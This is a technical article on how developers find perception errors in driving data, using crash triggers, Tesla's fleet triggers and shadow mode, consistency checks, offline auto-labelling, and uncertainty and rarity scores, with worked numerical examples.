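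The researchers couldn't drop the yaw-rate trigger, because without it they would have missed 17% of the events. Sudweeks trained a classifier to examine the shape of each swerve before a person watched the video. It removed 42% of the false triggers and kept more than 90% of the crashes and 80% of the near-crashes, although the test included only five crashes.

SHRP 2 also ran a small-scale trial in which the recorder in the car immediately uploaded a short clip when the car's movement resembled a crash. For the main search, reviewers went through the stored data, starting with the most violent movements, and the project identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Hankey and colleagues expect that many near-crashes remain undetected, including some serious ones, because how violently a car moves indicates the severity of a near-crash less reliably than the severity of a crash.

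### Errors without a sudden movement

Both studies looked for dangerous moments in human driving, when people often brake hard or swerve. The same thresholds can catch some perception errors. For example, if a driver-assistance system brakes hard for a phantom object, a braking trigger will save the clip. But when a detector misses an object, the car may not make any sudden movement.

Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) sees the person with the wardrobe box and stops evenly over 40 metres. The deceleration is

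$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{13.9^2}{2\times40}\approx2.4\ \text{m/s}^2\approx0.25\,g$$

SHRP 2's main braking trigger required a deceleration of 0.65 g, which this driver would reach only by stopping within about 15 metres. An attentive driver will rarely brake that hard, even if the detector never finds the pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 g would catch this stop, but also many ordinary stops at traffic lights.

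Some collisions also involve only low forces, such as hitting a kerb or a small animal. These made up 49 of the 82 crashes in the 100-Car study. Dingus and colleagues used a separate category, "proximity conflict", for cases in which a car came extraordinarily close to something and nobody took evasive action, apparently because they hadn't noticed. If the driver and the detector both miss a pedestrian who passes just in front of the car, the motion sensors will record nothing unusual.

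The researchers counted missed events by comparing each setting with the loosest one. They didn't count events that failed to trip even the loosest threshold, so the study's target for missed events couldn't measure how common those were.

### Tesla's 221 triggers

Modern cars can also run triggers on the outputs of their perception systems. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company did this. Tesla had begun selling cars without radar, so it needed a network that could estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from cameras alone. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, engineers wrote 221 triggers by hand to find training data for this network. The work took four months, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

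The table lists some of the triggers and comparisons that TechTalks describes. The last column considers whether each would save a clip in which the new network misses a pedestrian:

| Trigger or comparison | What it detects | Would it catch the missed pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|
| Between cameras | Inconsistent detections from different cameras | Only if another camera's view leads to a detection |
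| Camera and radar | An object that only one of them registers, or a mismatch in its measurements | Only if the radar registers the person |
| New and old network | Different outputs for the same scene | Only if the old network finds the person |
| Network and driver | Driving that doesn't fit the network's output | Only if the driver reacts |
| Tunnels | The car entering or leaving a tunnel | Only by chance |
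| Loaded roofs | A car with objects on top | Only by chance |

The first four detect a mismatch, and the last two detect a scene that engineers already expect to be difficult. A car without radar can't run the second comparison, so Tesla lost one source of independent evidence in the cars it built without radar.

The team trained the network on an initial dataset, then sent the network to customers' cars, where it ran in the background. When a trigger fired, the car sent back the clip. Engineers turned the wrong predictions into tests for later versions, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained the network. They went through this loop seven times.

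The final dataset contained six billion labelled objects. At the BDD price of $0.036 per box, labelling them by hand would have cost about $216 million. Tesla instead labelled them with networks too large to run in a car, and used radar and human reviewers to check the results. These networks could also use later frames, so if a cloud of snow hid a lorry for a second, they could work out where it was from the frames before and after. Karpathy didn't say how much correction people had to do.

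Dynamically Typed reports that the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the earlier combination of camera and radar. This doesn't show how much the triggers contributed, because Tesla also had more data, better labels and a new network. The accounts of the talk also don't include the share of uploaded clips that contained an error.

### Finding hidden stop signs

Karpathy gave a more detailed example in February 2020, which *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises. Tesla's Autopilot had trouble detecting stop signs that leaves partly covered. Engineers could tell partly because the boxes around these signs flickered. They used images from their existing dataset to train a separate model to recognise partly hidden signs, and sent it to the fleet with instructions to return similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands, which the engineers used to improve the model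 before adding it to the main system.

Karpathy's patent application, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes a small trigger classifier that runs alongside the car's main network. The main network processes the camera image as usual. The classifier takes an intermediate result from that network, instead of the raw image, and produces a score that helps determine whether the car uploads the data. Because the main network has already done most of the computing, each extra classifier adds little.

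This design might also help with missed objects. When the older detectors that Miller and colleagues studied missed an object, they had often placed a region on it but then classified that region as background. If a missed stop sign leaves a similar trace in the intermediate result, a trigger classifier could use that trace even though the final output contains no stop sign.

A trigger classifier can collect many training images even with low recall. If Tesla's present fleet passes a million partly hidden stop signs a day, a classifier that recognises only 2% of them would still collect 20,000 images a day. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the cars check one frame per second, 500 years of driving a day comes to about 16 billion frames, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 1.6 million useless uploads, or 80 for every real sign.

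The 20,000 images would also be a biased sample. They would show signs similar to the ones the engineers started with and would tend to leave out the most thoroughly hidden signs. Repeating the process could find harder examples, but only if each new classifier recognises signs that the last one missed.

The search also started from a flickering box, which appears when the detector finds the sign in some frames and misses it in others. If the detector had missed the sign in every frame, engineers would have needed another clue, such as drivers repeatedly stopping at a junction where the log showed no sign.

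### What shadow mode can test

Running a new system in the background is called shadow mode. Tesla said in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, that features in this mode operate "without actuating vehicle controls". The company could compare them with its existing Autopilot and with drivers' actions on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars.

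Shadow mode is well suited to testing perception, because a network's ability to detect a lorry ahead depends very little on whether it is also steering the car. Developers can therefore try a new detector in real traffic without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

Shadow mode is much less informative about driving decisions, because the background system's decisions never affect the car. Suppose the system steers half a degree too far left on a motorway at 25 m/s. In shadow mode, the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so every prediction starts from a good position and the error always looks small. If the system were in control and didn't correct itself, the car would drift about 22 centimetres every second and be more than a metre off course after five seconds. The system would then have to drive from a position that rarely appears in recordings of careful drivers.

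Other road users don't respond to the background system either. If the system would have merged into a gap but the human driver waited, the log can't show whether the driver behind would have made room. The log may contain the mismatch when the system would have braked for a phantom pedestrian, but it can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

Engineers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it encounters next. Elluswamy warned in 2025 that open-loop results that look amazing may not carry over to actual driving, and he called evaluation the hardest of the three problems he discussed.

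Tesla's partial solution is a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Developers can start from a recorded scene and let a new version of the driving system take over. In one recording Elluswamy showed, the car had come a little too close to a pedestrian. In the generated replay, a newer version started to move aside much earlier.

The replay exposes the system to consequences that shadow mode leaves out, but a network predicts them. These predictions are likely to be least reliable in rare scenes, where the simulator has few examples to learn from. A generated image could also lack the detail that made the detector fail in the original, such as a particular reflection or shadow.

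### Failures that nobody has named

After the 2021 talk, someone asked Karpathy whether software could generate the triggers. He answered that general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes", and gave tunnels as an example of a difficulty that a person has to intuit. Relying on people is a serious limitation, because the triggers then cover only what engineers have thought of or already seen go wrong. Dynamically Typed suggests unlit traffic lights on the back of a moving truck as a possible 222nd trigger, which few people would think to list before seeing it.

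A mismatch trigger avoids some of this problem because it doesn't need a name for the object. Elluswamy listed three ways Tesla collects data: explicit triggers, small networks that look for specific scenarios, and constant comparison of what the model predicted with what happened. If the model predicts that the car will continue at 50 km/h and the driver stops for someone carrying a wardrobe box, the car can save the clip even if no engineer has thought of that case.

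Karpathy's objection is still partly valid. Drivers stop to let out passengers or because they've changed their minds about the route, so a broad trigger, like takeovers, will produce many clips with no error. A named trigger can collect thousands of examples of one known weakness, which is more useful for retraining. The broad trigger is better for discovering a new weakness, provided that the weakness led to a mismatch.

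Since 2021, Tesla has switched to a driving network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Elluswamy said that the network can still output objects on request, but that only the control actions matter in the car. Comparing those actions with a human's, like relying on takeovers, misses perception errors that didn't affect the driving.

It also requires a human driver. Elluswamy's examples of rare scenes came from people driving manually. In early 2026 he said that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were operating without a safety driver. A car with no driver can still check its predictions of how other vehicles will move.

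The cars would also have to upload some clips at random to allow an audit of what the triggers miss. Elluswamy noted that such clips mostly show boring motorway driving.

Even a large random sample would leave a lot of uncertainty about how many failures the triggers miss. If reviewers watched 100,000 ten-second clips, or about 278 hours of driving, and found no missed failures, the rule of three would put the rate of missed failures below about one per 93 hours, with 95% confidence. A fleet that drives 500 years a day could still miss up to about 47,000 failures daily.

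## Can a recording expose its own perception errors?

Tesla's engineers noticed the partly hidden stop signs because the boxes around them flickered. A real sign can't vanish for a fifth of a second and come back, so the detector was wrong either when it reported the sign or when it didn't. More generally, objects persist, move smoothly and keep roughly the same size, and an object in view of several sensors should appear in the data from each of them. If a log violates one of these rules, something in it is wrong, whatever the confidence scores were. Developers can check the rules automatically on any saved recording, without labels or a reaction from the driver.

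### Ten frames of one pedestrian

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1.5 m/s, or 15 centimetres per frame. The detector finds the pedestrian in frames 1 to 4, detects nothing in frames 5 and 6, and finds them again in frames 7 to 10. All eight detections have confidence scores of about 0.9.

A tracker links the first four boxes and estimates the pedestrian's speed. The pedestrian has moved 45 centimetres by frame 4, so the tracker predicts 60 centimetres for frame 5 and 75 for frame 6, but it finds no box near either position. It predicts 90 centimetres for frame 7, and the detector reports a box at 92. The tracker adds this box to the same track, and the search flags frames 5 and 6 as suspected misses, which a search for low-confidence detections would not have found. It can also estimate the missing positions by drawing a straight line from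 frame 4 to frame 7, which puts them at about 61 and 76 centimetres.

Now suppose an oncoming car blocked the camera's view in frames 5 and 6. The log contains the same gap and the search raises the same flag, but the detector made no mistake.

When a tracker predicts a pedestrian where the detector reports none, lidar data can often show why. If the laser pulses aimed at the predicted position bounced off a nearer car, the view was blocked. If they came back from something the size of a person at the right distance, the detector missed a visible pedestrian. If they passed through that position and hit a wall behind it, nobody was there and the tracker's prediction was wrong.

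To find a gap in the detections, the search must use the detector's raw output. The car's own tracker may already have filled the gap, in which case a log of tracked objects won't show it.

### Missed cars in time and in stereo

*Failing to Learn* describes an early search of this kind for missed cars. One version flagged every tracked car without a matching detection. Another used two side-by-side cameras. It calculated how far each part of the scene shifted between the two images, used those shifts to move the detection boxes from the right image into the left one, and flagged any box with no counterpart there. A classifier then estimated whether each flag was a real miss, using features such as the box's size, position and overlap with other boxes.

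The researchers trained everything on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI, a public set of real driving recordings. Before the classifier stage, 65% to 87% of the tracker's flags and 54% to 81% of the stereo flags were real misses, depending on the detector. With the classifier, average precision (which summarises precision over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect) was 0.87 to 0.94 for the tracker and 0.77 to 0.88 for stereo.

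These detectors had never trained on real images, so there were many misses to find. Better detectors produced a higher share of correct flags in this test, but that trend probably can't continue down to one failure in 100,000 frames, because passing cars will still block the view however good the detector is. The scores also cover only cars that one of the searches flagged. A car the detector never found produced no flag, so it couldn't lower the average precision.

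The two searches found largely different errors. With the most accurate detector, the tracker flagged 1,335 predicted misses and stereo flagged 1,509, but both flagged only 493 of the same ones. Based on this overlap, a capture-recapture estimate is that such searches could find about 4,100 misses, of which these two found 2,351. The estimate is rough because some of the flags were false.

The researchers also plotted the flags on a map of Oxford. Several junctions had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. A map like this is useful even when many flags are false, because a cluster shows engineers where to look for a cause, such as trees or low sun.

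### Rules written as code

In 2020, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, proposed a general form for such checks. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. The researchers wrote each one in 60 lines of code or fewer, then checked 50 randomly chosen flags from each:

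| Rule | Share of flags with a real model error |
|---|---|
| An object must not disappear and quickly return | 96% |
| An object must not appear only for a moment | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes must not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and lidar boxes must agree | 98% |

On video from a street camera, some of the errors had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all boxes. (A vanished object has no score, so the researchers used the average of the boxes before and after the gap.)

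The high precision is partly due to weak detectors. In the driving test, the camera detector scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, and when a detector makes that many errors, most mismatches will be real errors. The researchers also couldn't apply the first two rules to the driving data, which had only two frames per second.

A hand-written rule needs a threshold, and somebody has to choose it. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, instead learned from existing labels how common each size and speed is for each class of object. Their system, Fixy, scores a track by averaging the logarithms of these likelihoods:

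$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

In the paper's example, a truck appears in two frames. Its volume has a likelihood of 0.37 in one frame and 0.39 in the other, and its speed has a likelihood of 0.21, which together give the track a score of −1.17. A lower score means a less plausible track, so a search for detector errors starts with the lowest-scoring tracks.

This can expose an error that is consistent over time. Suppose a detector labels the person with the wardrobe box as a "rubbish bin" with 0.9 confidence in every frame. Rubbish bins rarely cross the road at 1.5 m/s, so the track gets a very low score.

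To test this, the researchers first removed every error that the hand-written rules could find. Of the ten lowest-ranked tracks in each of five scenes, 82% contained an error, compared with 42% for a search based on uncertainty. Some of these errors had confidence as high as 95%. However, the errors were all wrong boxes or wrong classes, and the test didn't include objects without a box.

Learned rules can also be a problem for edge cases. Fixy may flag a correct box around an oddly shaped vehicle as an error because the box is implausible given the training labels.

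### Errors in human labels

Fixy can also find objects that human labellers missed. A detector runs over the labelled recording, and Fixy picks out the most plausible tracks that have no human label. In one 15-second scene, an exhaustive check found 24 objects without labels, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them among its top ten suggestions for each class. A manual search of a public dataset from Lyft found label errors in 32 of 46 scenes. Fixy also found a motorcycle close to the car that was in view for less than a second and that both the labelling company and an internal audit had missed.

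The earlier hand-written rules did much worse on human labels. A commercial service drew 469 boxes on street-camera images and gave 32 of them the wrong class. A rule that an object must keep the same label from frame to frame caught only four of these errors. One likely reason is that a person who mistakes a truck for a car will often make the same mistake in the next frame.

Physical rules can correct labels as well. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* adjusted human-drawn boxes until they followed paths that a real vehicle could drive, and found that some had been up to 2.5 metres out of place. The effect on benchmark scores was larger than the typical gain from a new detection method.

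### Rules written as logic

Other researchers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. Dokhanchi and colleagues developed a version for detectors in 2018. Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, gives an example: if a detector labels a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, the confidence must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. For object $k$ in frame $i$, with confidence $P_i(k)$, this is

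$$\text{class}_i(k)=\text{cyclist}\ \wedge\ P_i(k)>0.7\ \Rightarrow\ P_j(k)\ge0.6\quad\text{for } j=i+1,\dots,i+5$$

Scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.55 break the rule in the third frame. A cyclist who scores a steady 0.65 never breaks it.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) added rules about space, such as that objects must not jump from place to place and that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. It shows a detector changing a cyclist's label to pedestrian within three frames of a KITTI recording. Such changes can be dangerous. Before an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, several sensors had detected the person, but the system kept changing the person's class and so couldn't predict their path.

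A carmaker can put a formal rule in a contract with a supplier. Software can also check the rule during a drive, as *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated in a simulator. But the check depends on the tracker. If the tracker treats the pedestrian as a new object when the class changes, no single object has changed class, so the software finds no violation.

More recent work tries to avoid lists of named objects. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply temporal rules to a neural network's numerical summaries of its sensor data. They tested this on robots that handle objects, so it's unclear how well it would work in traffic.

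### Using later frames to label earlier ones

The checks so far flag suspicious frames, but they don't provide a full description of the scene to compare with the log. Software that runs after the drive can try to produce one, because it can also use frames recorded after the car made its decision.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a pedestrian at the kerb. At 60 metres, only a few laser pulses return from the pedestrian, and the detector reports nothing. At 30 metres, it reports a pedestrian with 0.9 confidence and keeps doing so until the car has passed. Rules that look for flickering detections or changes of class would miss this error, because the detection is stable once it appears. But offline software can track the pedestrian backwards from the clear frames and add the missing boxes to the earlier ones. Comparing these boxes with the log shows that the detection came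 30 metres, or about 2.2 seconds, late.

*DetZero* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps for lidar. A detector processes five frames at a time, and a tracker links its boxes forwards through the recording, then backwards, and merges the two results. The software then combines all the laser points that an object returned during the drive, as if scanning it from several sides at once. A car's size doesn't change, so the combined points give a good estimate of its dimensions even in frames where it returned very few. Finally, the software smooths the object's path and recalculates the confidence.

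*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026), a newer system from Qualcomm, keeps the car's tracker and adds a second pass after the drive. The second pass never changes the tracker's original output, so a developer can compare the two outputs directly. On KITTI, the full system missed 578 cars, compared with 1,252 for the published tracker it builds on, and breaks in tracks fell from 438 to 61. Some of this improvement came from changes to the tracker itself.

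The software fills a gap only if the object could physically have made the movement. When the researchers turned this test off, the software filled more gaps, but it also confused one object with another more often. They also had to adapt their rules to the frame rate. A limit on sideways movement that worked at ten frames a second appeared to reject correct matches at two, because objects move five times as far between frames.

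### How accurate are the automatic labels?

On vehicles in good view, automatic labels are about as accurate as human ones. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), three experienced labellers relabelled five recordings from Waymo's public dataset. The average labeller scored 86.45 against the official labels, and the automatic labels scored 85.37. Ma and colleagues' automatic labels later scored 90.24 on the same recordings.

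The comparison doesn't show that software labels driving data better than people do, because it covers only vehicles in five recordings that last 100 seconds in total. According to Ma and colleagues, the labellers also worked from single frames, while the official labels drew on several, so the software had the benefit of hindsight that the labellers lacked.

Their other results were weaker. The system found 58% of vehicles and 52% of pedestrians in Waymo's validation data, counting a track as found if one predicted track matched at least 80% of its boxes. The automatic labels also included fewer pedestrians than the human labels, particularly far from the car. A detector is likely to miss distant pedestrians too, so the automatic labels are weakest where they would be most useful for finding its errors.

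At longer range, people still label recordings by hand. *AevaScenes* (2026) found offline software too unreliable beyond 200 metres, so annotators labelled the recordings from scratch.

Position estimates for hidden objects become less accurate the longer the object is out of view. *BeyondSight* (2026) generated labels for objects that had dropped out of view. The average position error was 0.24 metres when the object was visible both before and after the gap, and 0.56 metres when the software had to extrapolate. The error averaged 0.14 metres over the first two seconds but 1.11 metres between four and six seconds, enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of a kerb.

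Automatic labels can be good enough for training. Ahuja and colleagues trained a detector with human labels for a quarter of Waymo's training recordings and automatic labels for the rest, and it reached 96.9% of the score it achieved with all human labels. Finding rare failures is harder, because a wrong label looks the same as a detector error until someone checks it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this review is slow because labelling models make unpredictable errors. The human labels may also be wrong. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026), some of the largest apparent errors in automatic vehicle sizes turned out to be mistakes in the human labels.

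### Which sensor was wrong?

To compare a lidar detector with a camera detector, software projects the three-dimensional lidar boxes onto the image and looks for camera boxes that overlap them. The example code from Kang and colleagues counts lidar boxes that have no overlapping camera box. This check misses every object that only the camera detector found, so a developer also needs to count camera boxes that have no overlapping lidar box.

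A mismatch doesn't show which output is wrong, but the raw data often settle the question:

| Mismatch | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the camera detector reports a pedestrian | A picture or reflection, or a real person whom the lidar detector missed | Whether the lidar points form a body or a flat surface |
| Only the lidar detector reports a pedestrian | Darkness or glare, or a post that resembles a person | The image, and later frames from closer up |
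| Only the radar reports an object | An echo off a second surface, or an object the other detectors missed | Whether laser pulses pass through the position |
| Every object is displaced in the same direction | A misaligned sensor or a clock error | Whether the displacement lasts for the whole drive |

When a camera detector mistakes a picture on the side of a van for a pedestrian, the lidar points lie flat against the van and reveal the error. Lidar points from a real person at dusk stand clear of the background and move from frame to frame.

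A vote among three sensors is simpler but less reliable. If the camera misses an object in the dark and the lidar returns only two or three points because the object is far away, a correct radar detection is outvoted. Radar also has faults, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists stray echoes, interference from other radars, and loss of signal strength in the amplifier. It therefore makes sense to weight each sensor according to the conditions and have a person review the cases that remain unclear.

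### Errors that break no rule

If every detector misses the person with the wardrobe box in every frame, the log contains no gap and no mismatch.

Hindsight helps only if the offline software recognises the person at some point. Ahuja and colleagues write that refinement "cannot manufacture detections it was not given". *KLDrive* (2026) pools the outputs of several detectors before filling gaps from neighbouring frames. This gives the software more chances to find an object, but at least one detector still has to detect it.

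A larger offline model may find more than the car's detector, but if both learned from the same labels, it may make the same errors. Some of these errors come from the model's design. For *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset of unusual road hazards, a network first labelled the lidar points, but it could only choose from a fixed list of classes, so annotators had to find the unknown hazards and mark them by hand.

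One way around this is to apply a rule to the raw measurements. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require every bounding box to contain a lidar point. A developer could reverse this and require every cluster of lidar points above the road surface to lie inside a bounding box. The person with the wardrobe box would break that rule even if no detector recognised them. Hedges, signposts and falling leaves would break it too, so the search would have to be limited to the car's path to keep false alarms manageable.

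*TRIM* (2026) instead summarises the activity in several layers of a lidar detector's network. A second model uses a sequence of these summaries to judge whether the detector has missed an object. This could flag an object that never received a box, but only if the miss affects the network's activity in a way the second model has learned to recognise.

A view from outside the vehicle offers more independent evidence of its perception errors. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses drone images to help label lidar data from a vehicle on the ground. The drone can see a pedestrian hidden from the vehicle by a van. The method needs a drone over the road during the drive, so it suits test routes better than customer fleets.

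## Do uncertainty and rarity scores find confident errors?

A log can pass every consistency check and still omit a pedestrian who was in plain view. A developer can look for signs of that error inside the detector's network, which contains far more information than its final list of boxes. An uncertainty score measures how undecided the network's output is, and a rarity score measures how much the input differs from the training data. One score can be high when the other is low. A network may give an ordinary car in fog a confidence of 0.5 and a vehicle unlike any in its training data a confidence of 0.95.

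### Entropy and ensembles

The simplest uncertainty score is entropy. If a detector gives a probability $p$ that there is a pedestrian at some position, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when $p$ is 0.5, and it approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The detector scored the person with the wardrobe box at 0.22, which gives an entropy of 0.53, so a search of the discarded candidates would rank this person fairly high. A score of 0.01 would give an entropy of only 0.06.

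High entropy can mean that the object is hard to make out, or that the network has had too few similar examples in training. To separate these causes, developers train several copies of a detector from different random starting values. This group is called an ensemble. They then calculate the mutual information, which is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the individual entropies:

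$$\mathrm{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Suppose three models each give a probability that the person with the wardrobe box is a rubbish bin:

| Outputs of the three models | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |

When the models disagree, the mutual information is 0.45, out of a maximum of 0.64 for three models. When all three give 0.50, all three are uncertain about the object, and more training data may not help. When all three give 0.95, they are confidently wrong, and both scores are the same as they would be if the object really were a rubbish bin. Real models would differ slightly, so the mutual information would be close to zero instead of exactly zero.

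If the car runs one of the two models that gave 0.95 in the split case, its log contains a confident error that disagreement within the ensemble reveals. Mutual information can therefore find confident errors that depend on the random details of training, but not those that every copy makes.

### How many confident errors do these scores miss?

Some driving software still relies on confidence. The system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) treats detections above a confidence threshold as reliable and marks only those below it as possibly unknown objects, so it would accept the "rubbish bin" without further checks.

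*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured the resulting limit on recall for language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It sampled five answers to each question. Many wrong answers showed no disagreement across the samples, so no score based on disagreement could have found them. This capped recall at 41% or 58% of errors, depending on the retrieval method, and at 16% in a stress test. With 20 samples, 68% of the errors on one set of questions still showed no disagreement.

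Mutual information is also a poor indicator of how serious an error is. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a network graded disease severity in medical images. Mutual information averaged 0.024 on 107 severe cases that the network graded as healthy, and 0.027 on 220 severe cases that it graded only one step too low.

Comparing different models finds some confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of language-model answers with the lowest uncertainty and found that other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. However, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models all got 6 of 46 questions wrong.

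*TRIM* directly tests whether scores can find missed objects in driving data. A lidar detector processed 6,019 frames, and about 15% contained an error, meaning a road user in the corridor up to 50 metres ahead with no matching box within 3 metres. The test counted every box that scored above 0.1, so searching the detector's low-scoring boxes would usually not have found these objects either. The table shows how well four scores picked out the frames with errors. The ranking score is the chance that a random frame with an error ranks above a random frame without one, so guessing would give 0.5.

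| Score | Ranking | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.436 | 96% |
| Rarity (distance from error-free training frames) | 0.617 | 87% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 76% |

Low confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with errors. This test used a crude version of the method, which took only the highest confidence score in each frame. It probably did badly because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, at least one of which usually gets a high score. A score for each position might do better.

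Even the best monitor would save little work on fleet recordings. It had a false-alarm rate of 24% at 50% recall. If 1 frame in 100,000 contained a failure, reviewers would have to check about 48,000 frames for each failure they found, compared with 100,000 if they chose frames at random.

Some missed objects do raise uncertainty. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) describes a driving system with no animals in its training data. The system never detected an animal in front of the car, but its epistemic uncertainty (the part that more training data could reduce) was high in those frames, so a search for high uncertainty would have found the misses. These misses are easier to find this way than a missed pedestrian in an ordinary coat, because animals were entirely new to the detector.

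### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A search for low confidence works best if a detector's confidence falls along with its accuracy. In bad-weather and night tests by Mahin and colleagues, whether this happened depended on the detector's design. The three YOLO detectors kept their expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.03 in every condition. Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Only 6% to 35% of DETR's boxes were correct at night, depending on the type of object, so most of that error must have been overconfidence.

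A search for low scores would fail on DETR because it probably gave many wrong boxes high scores, and on the YOLO detectors because their main problem was missed objects, which had no box to score. Lowering the score threshold may recover some missed objects, but developers can't be sure how many. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that two studies of the problem tuned their thresholds on familiar conditions, so neither can guarantee a miss rate in unfamiliar ones.

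Confidence scores also affect how to judge a search. If a search returns 200 detections at 0.95 confidence, about ten should be wrong even with perfect calibration, so finding ten confident errors is no better than chance. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) therefore compares the number of errors found with the number that the confidence scores $\hat p_i$ predict:

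$$\text{discovery ratio}=\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_i (1-\hat p_i)}$$

Thirty errors among the 200 detections would give a ratio of 3. But if the detector is overconfident, even a random selection will have a ratio above 1, so a developer should also label a random sample with similar confidence and compare the two ratios. Missed objects have no confidence score, so the ratio doesn't cover them.

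### Training a network to predict failures

The monitor in *TRIM* learned from labelled examples of the detector's misses. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) had earlier tried a related idea on a drone flying through a forest. The drone used distances estimated from a single camera to choose a path between the trees. While collecting data, the researchers also used a stereo camera, which measured distances more reliably, so they could automatically calculate the share of possible flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged clear or blocked. They then trained a separate network to predict that share from the images and the motion between them.

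The predictor identified bad distance estimates better than the drone software's own uncertainty did. For one of the three distance-estimation methods tested, that uncertainty was close to chance at identifying them. The predictor used only the camera images, so a confident output from the drone's software couldn't affect its predictions. In test flights it raised alerts for overexposed images, sudden rotations and open ground, which were not in its training data. A carmaker could use lidar in the same way to label a camera system's failures without paying annotators.

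Recent results on driving images are mixed. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a network on a detector's internal features to predict which images contained a missed object. For DETR on the BDD driving images, its ranking score was 0.805, barely above the 0.798 for a network that used only the detector's confidence scores. The gap was wider for Faster R-CNN on the KITTI recordings, where the scores were 0.842 and 0.735.

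Confidence did much better here than in *TRIM*, perhaps because Keser and Knoll trained a network to interpret the scores. It may also be because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss, so a predictor can get a good ranking score by recognising them. That wouldn't help it find one missed pedestrian on a quiet street. Failure predictors also have to be trained on misses that somebody has already found, and they may not recognise a miss with a different cause.

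### Measuring how unusual a scene is

Density estimation is one way to measure rarity. A detector's network summarises each object as a list of numbers, called features, which are usually similar for similar objects. Software estimates how densely the training examples are packed around a new object's features, and the object counts as rare if that region is sparse.

Another approach scores scenes by reconstruction error. A network learns to compress ordinary scenes into a few numbers and rebuild them. If a rebuilt scene differs a lot from the original, the original is probably unusual. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes a similar method for movement, in which a network learns normal driving and the score is the difference between the predicted and actual paths.

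An isolation forest needs no model of normal driving. It picks a random feature, such as the change in speed, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this until every example is on its own. Unusual examples take fewer cuts to separate. If $\bar h$ is the average number of cuts over many such trees, the score is

$$s=2^{-\bar h/c}$$

where $c$ depends on how many examples each tree contains. With 256 examples, $c$ is about 10.2, so an example that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5 and one that takes four scores 0.76.

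Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied this method to 100 hours of test drives on European roads. They divided the recordings into six-second windows and described each by features such as relative change in speed, weather, lane keeping, and time-to-collision with detected vehicles. They also tried a "deep" version, which first passes the features through 50 networks with random weights so that straight cuts can separate examples that would otherwise need curved cuts.

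The recordings were unlabelled, so the researchers checked the results against hand-written rules for unusual windows. Of the 100 windows that the deep version scored highest, 84 matched a rule, compared with 65 for the ordinary version and 12 for a random selection. The 84% is the precision of the top 100, although the paper describes it as the share of rule-based anomalies detected. The rules selected 550 windows in total, so that share would be about 15%. The 12 matches in the random selection are also more than expected, because the 550 windows made up only about 2% of the data. The researchers may have used looser rules for that comparison.

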